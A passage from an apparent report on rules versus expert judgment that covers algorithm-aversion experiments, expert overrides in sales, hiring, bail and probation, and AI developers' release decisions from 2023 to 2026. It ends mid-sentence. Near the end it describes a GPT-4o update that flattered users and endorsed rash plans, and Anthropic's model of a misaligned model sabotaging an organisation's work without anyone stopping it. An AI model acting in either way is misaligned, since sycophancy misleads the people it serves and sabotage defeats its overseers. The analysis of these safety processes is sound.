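Participants found permission to change a forecast by 2 percentiles almost as attractive as permission to change it by 10, although a change of 2 can hardly correct a forecast that is typically wrong by 17.5. They seem to have wanted some say in the result more than they wanted to correct any particular error. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) describes automated decisions as a trade in which people give up control to get a better outcome. Many participants in the forecasting experiment accepted that trade once they could keep a little control.

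Small adjustments to the model's forecasts did little damage to accuracy. In another experiment, participants used the model for ten forecasts, learned how well they had done and then chose a method for the next ten. Those who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles missed by an average of 17.9 percentiles, compared with 18.2 for those who chose the unaltered model, 20.3 for those who chose to use the model as freely as they liked and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. Part of these differences may reflect the kind of person who chose each method.

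Letting people change a model's forecasts without limit was riskier than restricting their changes. In a version of the experiment about airlines, some participants could change ten of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount. Of these, 77% chose to use the model, compared with 47% of those who could not change its forecasts. The participants who could make changes were no more accurate than those who could not, partly because some of them made large changes.

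Being able to adjust the model's forecasts also made people more forgiving. Participants who had to use the forecasts unchanged became less satisfied when they learned their results, but those who could adjust them did not. In the next round, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it without changes, compared with only 12% of the others.

A replication with a similar title, *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2024), only partly confirmed the benefit of adjustment and reported problems in reproducing the earlier results. It also tested whether people would accept a model more readily if they had helped design it. Letting people choose the model's training method reduced aversion, but letting them choose its inputs did not, so a company can't assume that its staff will trust a rule just because they picked the tests that go into it.

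### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise their answer. They then calculated how much the advice had influenced each person:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below his actual weight. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average of other people's guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took an average of those guesses. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they were told it came from an algorithm, and 30% of the way when they were told it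 came from other people.

People also preferred algorithmic advice in more subjective tasks. When participants predicted the chart positions of pop songs, they gave advice a weight of 0.37 if it came from an algorithm and 0.21 if it came from people. When they predicted how attractive someone would find a possible date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, offering a better chance of a $100 bonus for accuracy. On average the researchers expected people to favour human advice, so belief in algorithm aversion was apparently more widespread than the evidence justified.

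Even so, participants gave the algorithm too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, some received one random person's guess and others received an algorithm's average of 314 guesses. Participants gave the single guess a weight of 0.24, when about 0.5 is usually right, and gave the average a weight of 0.34, when the right weight was close to 1. They relied more on the algorithm than on the stranger, but they also underweighted it by more.

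### Professionals who discounted advice

Logg and colleagues also recruited 70 people who worked in American national security and compared them with 301 members of the public. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017.

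The public gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to advice labelled as coming from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice appeared to come from people, but the professionals did worse than the public when it appeared to come from an algorithm, because the public made better use of it.

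The study is good evidence that these professionals discounted advice, but weaker evidence that doing so generally harms accuracy. The accuracy result rests on three events, and the advice on one of them was poor, giving a 12% chance of sanctions that a government then imposed on December 29, 2016. Anyone who started with a higher probability would have been more accurate if they ignored that advice. The professionals also discounted human advice, which suggests confidence in their own judgment more than a dislike of algorithms.

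### How far the two sets of results agree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in design. Dietvorst's participants had to choose between a model and a human, and many had watched the model make mistakes. In most of Logg's experiments, people could blend the advice with their own estimate and never learned how accurate the adviser was. Logg's experiments also usually compared an algorithm with other people rather than with the participants themselves.

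Logg and colleagues repeated Dietvorst's airline task without practice cases to test whether people treat their own forecasts differently from another person's. They found that 88% of people chose the model over another participant's forecast and 66% chose it over their own. Attachment to their own judgment therefore made a sizeable difference, but most people still chose the model. In Dietvorst's group without practice, a somewhat lower 54% chose the model, but both teams found people fairly willing to use a model before they had seen it fail.

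The remaining disagreement is about how people react to errors. *Algorithm appreciation* mentions a 1999 experiment in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, another set of prediction experiments, aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error shrank or the human's grew. In Dietvorst's airline studies, aversion occurred even when the model had half the error. Perhaps people respond more sensibly to a summary of two track records than to a series of individual mistakes, but these experiments don't establish that.

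### Hoping for a perfect forecast

Einhorn's idea has more support when outcomes are very uncertain. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) found in nine studies with 4,820 participants that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 seems larger to them than the difference between missing by 10 and missing by 12.

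An invented example shows why this can make a worse forecaster attractive. A model misses by 8 points every time. A human expert is exactly right half the time and misses by 20 the other half, for an average error of 10. The model is better on average. But suppose that people's disappointment grows with the square root of the error:

- model: √8 ≈ 2.8
- expert: (√0 + √20) ÷ 2 ≈ 2.2

By this measure the expert seems better, because the occasional perfect forecast outweighs the bad ones. If large errors do disproportionate harm, the ranking should reverse. For example, squaring the errors gives the model a score of 64 and the expert an average of 200, where lower is better.

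In one experiment described by Chicago Booth, where Dietvorst works, participants paid more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to upgrade to others with the same average performance and expected earnings. In other experiments, the researchers made the outcome harder to predict and let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that followed the best possible strategy. The added uncertainty made perfect forecasts less likely for everyone, but participants chose their own forecasts more often. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts had a better chance of being perfect.

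Another of Dietvorst's studies suggests that people hold algorithms to a separate standard. According to a second article from Chicago Booth, participants who had learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal stayed with their own forecasts, even when they expected the algorithm to do better. Dietvorst attributes this to people treating human judgment as the default and asking whether an algorithm is good enough to replace it, when they should be asking which of the two is better.

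### What remains of the effect

Researchers use "algorithm aversion" to mean different things. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, distinguish preferring a human to an algorithm that generally performs better, the only form that is plainly a mistake, from "softer" forms, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about which is better.

The finding that people abandon a model after seeing its errors has held up, though few researchers have repeated the original experiment. *Replication report resources*, a guide for students planning replications, lists only one published attempt, in which Jung and Seiter (2021) repeated the larger airline study and found an effect of similar size, about 14 percentage points.

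The evidence for a general dislike of algorithms is much more mixed. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people preferred AI only when they both saw it as more capable than humans and thought the decision did not need to take account of someone's individual circumstances. They preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations in those cases, and humans by 0.50 standard deviations in all others. The preference for AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour, so asking staff whether they trust a tool may overstate how much they will use it.

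MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), an account of the same work, reports that people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection, and humans for tasks such as therapy and job interviews. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, attributes the resistance to AI to people's wish to be seen as unique. His explanation resembles Allport's objection to statistics, but it concerns people who are the subject of a decision. An expert judging someone or something else may not feel that wish.

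Recent experiments on advice have had mixed results. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues again found that people discount advice less when they believe it comes from an algorithm. In one experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept an algorithm's advice than a human's but agreed with it just as often. The American Marketing Association describes research in which people making their own decisions tended to prefer human advice, while bystanders judging the content had no significant preference. The evidence suggests that people don't reject algorithms by default, but become less willing to rely on one after watching it fail, when the outcome is very uncertain or when the alternative is their own judgment.

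### What this predicts for AI developers

All three conditions could easily apply to the people who decide whether to release an AI model. But none of these experiments studied those people, so any prediction about their behaviour is an inference.

Suppose the scoring rule at Alder's developer has failed twice, once by clearing a model that helped novices and once by delaying a harmless one. Everyone at the company remembers both failures. The committee has probably made mistakes too, but nobody has kept a record of them. Judging by the experiments, the staff will lose confidence in the rule but not in the committee. Dietvorst's participants did this even when they saw both records side by side, so people who see only the rule's failures should be at least as likely to do it.

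Uncertainty should strengthen the preference for expert judgment. The staff may decide that the rule isn't reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe and hand the decision to the committee, without asking whether the committee meets the same standard. Some may also hope that a gifted expert will see exactly what a new model can do, which is especially dangerous when the worst errors matter most. High stakes could strengthen the preference further. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), summarising earlier research, notes that ethical concerns increase aversion when automated advice influences high-risk decisions.

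The effect of expertise is less clear. Results from the national security professionals suggest that specialists will discount any outside advice, including a risk model's estimate and an external red team's report. But the experiment closest to AI safety work suggests otherwise. Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, gave 57 computer science master's students reports on software flaws from the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre. The students disagreed with a recommendation more often when the researchers attributed it to an AI. Those with more security expertise disagreed less, and expertise in machine learning made no difference. The researchers call the study preliminary, and its participants were students with some security experience rather than seasoned professionals, but it is a reason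 not to assume that expertise always makes people less willing to accept advice.

The adjustment experiments suggest that staff would accept a formal rule more readily if they could change its result slightly. Adjustments would be harder to allow safely with a release rule than with a forecast, because the rule's answer is yes or no. Alder's trial produced a ratio of 1.5, exactly the cut-off. A committee allowed to lower that ratio by 0.1 could release the model immediately, but the same change would make no difference if the ratio were 3. Small adjustments would therefore matter only in close cases, when the committee is most likely to want them.

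Aversion may also be weaker at AI companies than in the experiments. Their staff work with numbers, and in Logg's weight-guessing task more numerate people relied more on the algorithm. A release decision also doesn't require anyone to treat a patient or job applicant as an individual. Participants in Dietvorst's studies rejected a model that really was better. But nobody has shown that a rule like Alder's predicts harm better than a committee does, so staff who abandon it after two failures might be right.

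Financial incentives make the behaviour harder to interpret. Participants in these forecasting experiments earned money for accuracy, whereas Alder's developer earns more if it releases the model. Algorithm aversion should make the developer's staff distrust a rule that has failed, whether it would allow or delay a release. If they overrule it only when it delays a release, commercial interest is the more likely explanation.

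## What happens when experts may override a rule

In many workplaces, professionals see a rule's recommendation and may override it. Some employers and courts record the outcomes, so researchers can check whether the overrides helped. Grove and Meehl had almost no such data in 1996, when they told experts to set a high bar for overruling a formula. Researchers have since studied overrides by sales planners, hiring managers, bail judges and officers who supervise offenders.

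### Keeping score

Suppose a rule gives the right answer to 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Experts override 100 of its answers, 65 of which were right. Each override reverses the answer, so the experts spoil 65 right answers and correct 35 wrong ones, and the number of right answers falls to 770.

If the rule was right in a share r of n overridden cases, then:

change in correct answers = n × (1 − 2r)

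The experts break even when r is one half, which here means being right in 50 of their 100 overrides. The rule's accuracy in the other 900 cases doesn't change that break-even point. These experts had some skill at finding cases where the rule was weaker than usual, since it was right in 80% of all cases but only 65% of the ones they picked. If they had picked cases at random, the total would have fallen to about 740. Even so, overriding the rule helps only where it is more likely to be wrong than right.

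The break-even point moves when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose allowing something dangerous is nine times as bad as stopping something harmless. An expert who changes "allow" to "stop" then needs to be right more than one time in ten, while one who changes "stop" to "allow" needs to be right more than nine times in ten.

To keep this score, someone has to know both what the expert's answer led to and what the rule's answer would have led to. Often nobody can observe the second. Researchers studying dismissed drug alerts in hospitals got around this by asking reviewers for their opinion, which is another expert judgment. Other researchers have found ways to use outcomes instead.

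### Sales forecasts

Expert overrides are easiest to judge in sales forecasting, because actual sales become known whichever forecast the company used. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Software predicted demand for each product from past sales, and staff could then change the number, for instance because a promotion was coming. In three of the four companies, the changes made forecasts more accurate on average.

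*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same research, gives more detail. It covers 66,068 forecasts, of which staff changed 19%. Three manufacturers, which forecast monthly, changed between 61% and 92% of theirs. A retailer, which forecast weekly, changed 14% in one group of products and 8% in another. The direction of the change mattered a great deal:

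| Change | Median error before | Median error after | Went the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, raised | 21.2% | 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% | 21% |

Lowering a forecast usually made it more accurate. At the manufacturers, raising one typically helped a little, but some increases were so wrong that the average error for raised forecasts rose from 29% to 40%. At the retailer, raising a forecast doubled the typical error. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism, since people who plan a promotion tend to expect it to work.

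Larger increases were also more likely to go the right way. When the researchers split the manufacturers' increases by size, 74% of the larger half went the right way, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For the retailer's increases, the figures were 61% and 36%. This is probably because staff made large changes when they had solid information and small ones when they had a hunch. A change improves a forecast if it goes the right way and is less than twice as large as it should be. If the software predicts 100 sales and the company makes 120, any final forecast between 100 and 140 is an improvement. Small changes seldom overshoot, so when they failed to improve a forecast, it was usually because they went the wrong way.

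This complicates the lesson of Dietvorst's experiments, in which people were more willing to use a model when they could make small adjustments, and accuracy suffered little. A company that allowed only small changes to its sales forecasts would block many of the most helpful changes while still allowing many useless ones.

The retailer's software was also a weak benchmark for the staff's judgment. Staff made its forecasts more accurate when they lowered them, but repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than either the software's forecasts or the staff's.

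### Hiring

An employer doesn't find out how the applicants it rejected would have done. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that were filling simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could use or ignore the rating. The researchers measured success mainly by how long hires stayed, because many left within about three months, after weeks of paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter, so the ratings contained useful information.

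After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers made 91,000 hires. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone and left a higher-rated applicant for the same jobs unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the maximum number of exceptions possible with their applicants.

They then compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or roughly ten percentage points, hired people who stayed in the job for about 6% less time. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people.

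Some applicants whom a manager passed over got a job a month or more later, so their stays can be compared with those of the applicants hired ahead of them. Greens who had lost out to a red applicant stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows who had lost out to a red stayed 12% longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. These applicants may not be typical of those rejected, since someone eventually hired them.

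Data on hourly output from six of the firms showed no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays in return for better workers. The data did not include job offers, so if all the green applicants turned a job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. That explanation is less likely because the result also held where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs.

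The study shows that the managers who overrode the test most had worse results, but some of their exceptions may still have been good. Judgment may also be more useful in complicated jobs. Hoffman and colleagues mention research in which reviewers of scientific proposals contributed useful information that CVs and other measures did not capture.

### Bail

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The law required judges to release most defendants before trial while keeping missed court dates and new arrests low. An algorithm scored each defendant on facts such as age and past convictions, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. No one learns whether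 a judge was right to detain a defendant, because a defendant in jail cannot skip a court date or commit a crime outside.

A judge who releases more people will probably release riskier ones, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. The judge had kept some of those people in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released.

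They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the misconduct rate among those defendants is close to what it would be if all of them were released. The researchers fitted a line through all the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Without random assignment, they could only have said that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The ends of that range come from assuming that every detained defendant would have behaved well, or that every one would have behaved badly.

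That share was an estimated 90%. Overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the uncertainty is large, with a 95% range of roughly 41% to 97%.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The differences between judges are probably not due to luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their results in the second half. The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic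 factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would have trouble identifying them. A background in law enforcement made a judge less likely to be in the stronger group, but no other characteristic, including experience, political affiliation and a law degree, made a detectable difference. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the researchers could not reliably say how well any particular judge had done.

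Judges also sometimes change how often they override recommendations for reasons that have little to do with better information. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges up for re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

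### Supervising offenders

Officers who supervise offenders in the community can see how everyone they supervise turns out, but an override may itself change the outcome. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) examined 259,571 people under US federal supervision. A score based on 15 items put each person into one of four risk levels. Officers changed the level for 10.6% of them, nearly always raising it. About half of these changes followed policies on particular groups, mainly sex offenders, and the rest were at the officer's discretion.

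Cohen and colleagues checked how well the old and new risk levels predicted arrests over the next two years. They measured how often a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person without one, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Among people whose level officers had changed, the old levels scored 0.67 and the new ones 0.56. Much of the drop came from putting nearly all the reclassified sex offenders in the top level, which made it impossible to tell them apart. For discretionary changes alone, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.63.

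Accuracy fell even though officers had to justify each discretionary change and get a supervisor's approval. The officers most often cited substance abuse, which the score already covered, so they may have counted the same evidence twice, as Agarwal's radiologists did.

Other studies have mostly found the same pattern. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) covered 40,539 people in Ontario and found overrides in 15.4% of cases, 94.1% of which raised the person's risk level. The changed levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. In an Ohio study of young offenders that Cohen and colleagues summarise, overrides were rarer, at 7%, and the drop in accuracy could have been due to chance.

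These comparisons may be unfair to the officers, because the closer supervision that comes with a higher level may itself prevent crimes. Cohen and colleagues doubt this explanation, because 15.0% of the people with overrides had a new arrest whether they are sorted by their old levels or their new ones. But both sortings count the same people and the same arrests, so the two figures would match whether or not closer supervision prevented crimes.

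*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) estimates the effect of overrides using 8,352 parole cases in Georgia with scores close to the cut-offs between supervision levels. Officers overrode the recommended level in 26% of these cases, choosing stricter supervision in 1,254 and lighter supervision in 941. The study treats the assignment of officers to parolees as random in order to separate the effect of an override from the kind of person who receives one. Stricter overrides reduced reoffending, and lighter ones made no significant difference.

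Some overrides that look like bad predictions may therefore have been good decisions. But the Georgia result doesn't show that the officers picked the right people, because closer supervision might have helped anyone near the cut-off.

### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how flawed human judgment is, and Gary Klein for studying experts whose intuition works remarkably well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) compared their views and found that they largely agreed. They concluded that experts' intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the cues experts notice to reliably indicate what will happen, and the experts must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The first condition doesn't require certainty. Poker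 players can't know the next card, but they can learn which bets pay off over many hands. The second condition depends on the first because experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable (Larrick and Feiler, *Expertise in Decision Making*).

Sales planners come closest to meeting both conditions. Demand follows partly regular patterns, planners see the result within a week or a month, and their overrides helped in most of the companies. But they stayed too optimistic despite this prompt feedback. When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast just after changing the previous one in the wrong direction, the increase was wrong 43% of the time. The retailer's staff got feedback sooner and did worse. Promotions may differ too much for staff to learn much from last month's about the next one. Staff may also have had reasons to want a high forecast. In an earlier study of a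 multinational company, which Fildes and colleagues cite, 92% of forecasters thought office politics influenced their forecasts.

Hiring managers and bail judges get much poorer feedback. The managers in Hoffman's study generally did not supervise the people they hired, and they learned nothing about most of those they turned away. A judge never finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved. Experienced judges did not do noticeably better than inexperienced ones, which suggests that the job does not teach judges to predict misconduct. But these conditions can't account for everything, because all the judges worked under them and a tenth still beat the algorithm.

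Supervision officers hear about new arrests, but when someone under close supervision stays out of trouble, the officer can't tell whether the override worked or was unnecessary.

In any field, deciding when to override a rule is also a hard test of intuition, because overrides are best justified in rare cases, like Meehl's broken leg, and experts have had the least practice with those.

### A catastrophe that has not happened

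All these studies relied on outcomes that happen often. In the bail study, about 15% of released defendants missed court or were arrested again, which gave the researchers thousands of cases. The catastrophes that AI developers worry about when they release a model have never happened, so no one can count outcomes in the same way.

Suppose a rule calls for stopping 100 times and experts override it every time. Each time, the true chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000. There is a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong and the experts appear to have been right all 100 times. But if a catastrophe would be more than 999 times as bad as stopping, every override was a bad bet, despite the perfect record.

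Overrides in the cautious direction leave even less evidence. If experts stop something that the rule would have allowed, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise, just as nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues could estimate this for defendants because some judges released almost everyone. To do the same for catastrophes, researchers would need decision-makers who allowed almost everything, and enough resulting disasters to estimate how often they happen.

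Experts deciding whether to override a rule have had no feedback on their judgments about catastrophe, the outcome that matters most. Their confidence, however sincere, therefore does not meet Kahneman and Klein's second condition for trusting intuition, which is enough opportunity to learn from feedback. They can still track their accuracy on questions that get answered, such as whether a safeguard will survive a month of attempts to break it. A good record is evidence of skill at judging safeguards, but someone would still have to judge how far it applies to catastrophes.

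## How AI developers have made safety decisions, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, a document in which a company explains how it will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. By December 2025 twelve companies had such a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds. Companies used these policies to set out what they planned to settle by rule, but how they chose in practice is visible only in a few well-documented decisions.

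### What the policies fix in advance

The threshold in the Alder example, "significant help" to people with basic training, is close to a real one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets a threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. The policy describes the ability and the safeguards that should accompany it, but doesn't define "significantly" with a score. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give much detail about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models are safe.

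Anthropic is much more precise about who decides. Its experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. The officer also makes the judgment calls about what the policy means. The board of directors normally hears about the decision afterwards. It must approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models would pose anyway.

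One of Anthropic's thresholds, for automated research, does include a number. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably include AI doing the research. "Dramatically" means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which is equivalent to having nine times the computing power. At double the rate, two years of progress would happen in one, equivalent to 9 × 9 = 81 times the computing power.

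Even here, the answer depends mostly on human judgment. Someone must estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, judge whether automation plausibly explains much of the difference, and say what the company "expects".

OpenAI's similar policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools they had in 2021. OpenAI must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders make the final decision. When OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to meet new legal requirements, it said that the first remained the foundation. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote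 its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under version 3.0 of its policy, from September 2025, a model reaches the first level for weapons if the help it gives people with low to medium resources would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This wording is closer to a risk threshold than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because it concerns harm as well as ability. But someone has to estimate the expected harm, and the company's own committees judge whether the case for release is good enough.

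Microsoft is unusually open about why it prefers qualitative thresholds to numerical ones. In a passage that METR quotes, it says they offer "important flexibility" while people are still learning how to assess these risks. METR found two exceptions to the general pattern, xAI and the coding company Magic, which both relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. Magic's original policy, for example, required a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once a model scored 50% on a public programming benchmark. A rule like this is easy to check but also easy to get wrong, because a programming score is only loosely related to the ability to cause a disaster. Magic used the score to decide when to test further, rather than whether to release a model.

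### An update that felt wrong

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and rash plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI described its decision to release the update in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had done well on automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that could confirm or refute this. The company relied on the test and trial results rather than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

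OpenAI's release of the update is the clearest case of a developer trusting numbers over expert judgment. No rule required the release, so people still chose which evidence to believe. They chose the numbers, as Meehl's followers would usually recommend, and it went badly for two reasons. The tests did not measure flattery, much as the formula for predicting cinema visits left out broken legs. And because people tend to enjoy flattery, the model's fault probably raised its score in the user trial.

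The testers were also well placed to have a useful hunch. They had talked to many versions of the model, and people can tell within minutes of talking to a model whether its replies are fawning. Their situation came close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition.

We still can't tell from one failure how often such hunches are right. The public knows about these testers' doubts because the update failed. If testers feel uneasy about ten updates and only one is bad, a company that always listened to them would hold back nine good ones. Dawes and colleagues made the same objection to finding causes in a reoffender's file after the fact.

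Afterwards OpenAI promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. Dietvorst's participants also lost faith in a model after seeing it fail, but OpenAI had a better reason, because it had found a specific gap in its measurements. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, as Meehl would have advised.

### When a company can't rule out danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, as a precaution. Under a 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give significant help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models.

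OpenAI followed almost the same reasoning that July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on the web. The company said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as "High".

In both cases the tests were inconclusive, so the companies relied on judgment and chose caution. That makes sense if missing a real danger is much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. The precaution was also a fairly small burden, because both companies could still release their models. These decisions are therefore weak evidence of what either company would do if caution meant giving up a product.

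On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a "Critical" model even during development, so the judgment affected Astra's development as well as its release.

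A safeguard can fail even after a developer decides to use it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of the filters it introduced with Opus 4 had not been running everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that they were off for 133 million chats by Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap and then revised its past rating of the risk. Assessing the model's capabilities, whether with a scoring rule or a committee, would not have revealed the gap.

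### Asking the staff

By early 2026, Anthropic needed to know whether its models could do the work of its own researchers. In its February risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low. It based this partly on a survey of how staff used Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time.

METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because Anthropic had asked too few people, given them too few possible answers and framed the questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A single answer can matter in a small survey, as a single novice did in the Alder trial. If none of 15 randomly chosen researchers thinks a model could replace a colleague, up to 18% of the company's researchers might still think so, at 95% confidence.

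A larger survey would reduce that error but not the chance that everyone is wrong in the same way. METR pointed to its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In an experiment it published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed they had been about 20% faster. If Anthropic's staff had overestimated their models in the same way, their "no" would have been more reassuring than it looked. But the programmers had misjudged how AI affected their speed on tasks they had just finished, while Anthropic also needed to know what its models might do next.

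METR also objected that Anthropic's argument focused on full automation. AI could greatly speed up research, and so cause some of the same dangers, long before it replaced every researcher.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the report to go on. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public reports that the model had automated a major field of research. Judgment again filled a gap, this time in support of a reassuring conclusion. In an earlier review, METR had also received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Ordinary readers had only the published report and METR's word.

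### A formula filled with words

Anthropic's next assessment, its *Risk Report* (2026), looked much more like a calculation. It appeared on August 14 and covered the company's models up to July 15, including one it had no plans to release. One part is about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The worry is that a misaligned model with wide access to an important organisation might sabotage that organisation's work and make a later catastrophe more likely.

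Anthropic lists eight pathways by which this could happen and writes the expected harm as a sum:

expected harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through other pathways + harm from deliberate tampering

It then divides the harm through the eight pathways into three kinds. Some misalignment is already known. Some might be severe and unknown, and either affect the model's behaviour nearly everywhere or appear only in particular situations. For each kind, the harm is roughly a product:

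how likely it is × how much harm it would do × the chance that nobody stops the harm

This has the same form as Murray and colleagues' risk model, and as the trees that nuclear engineers use. But Anthropic rates the factors in words:

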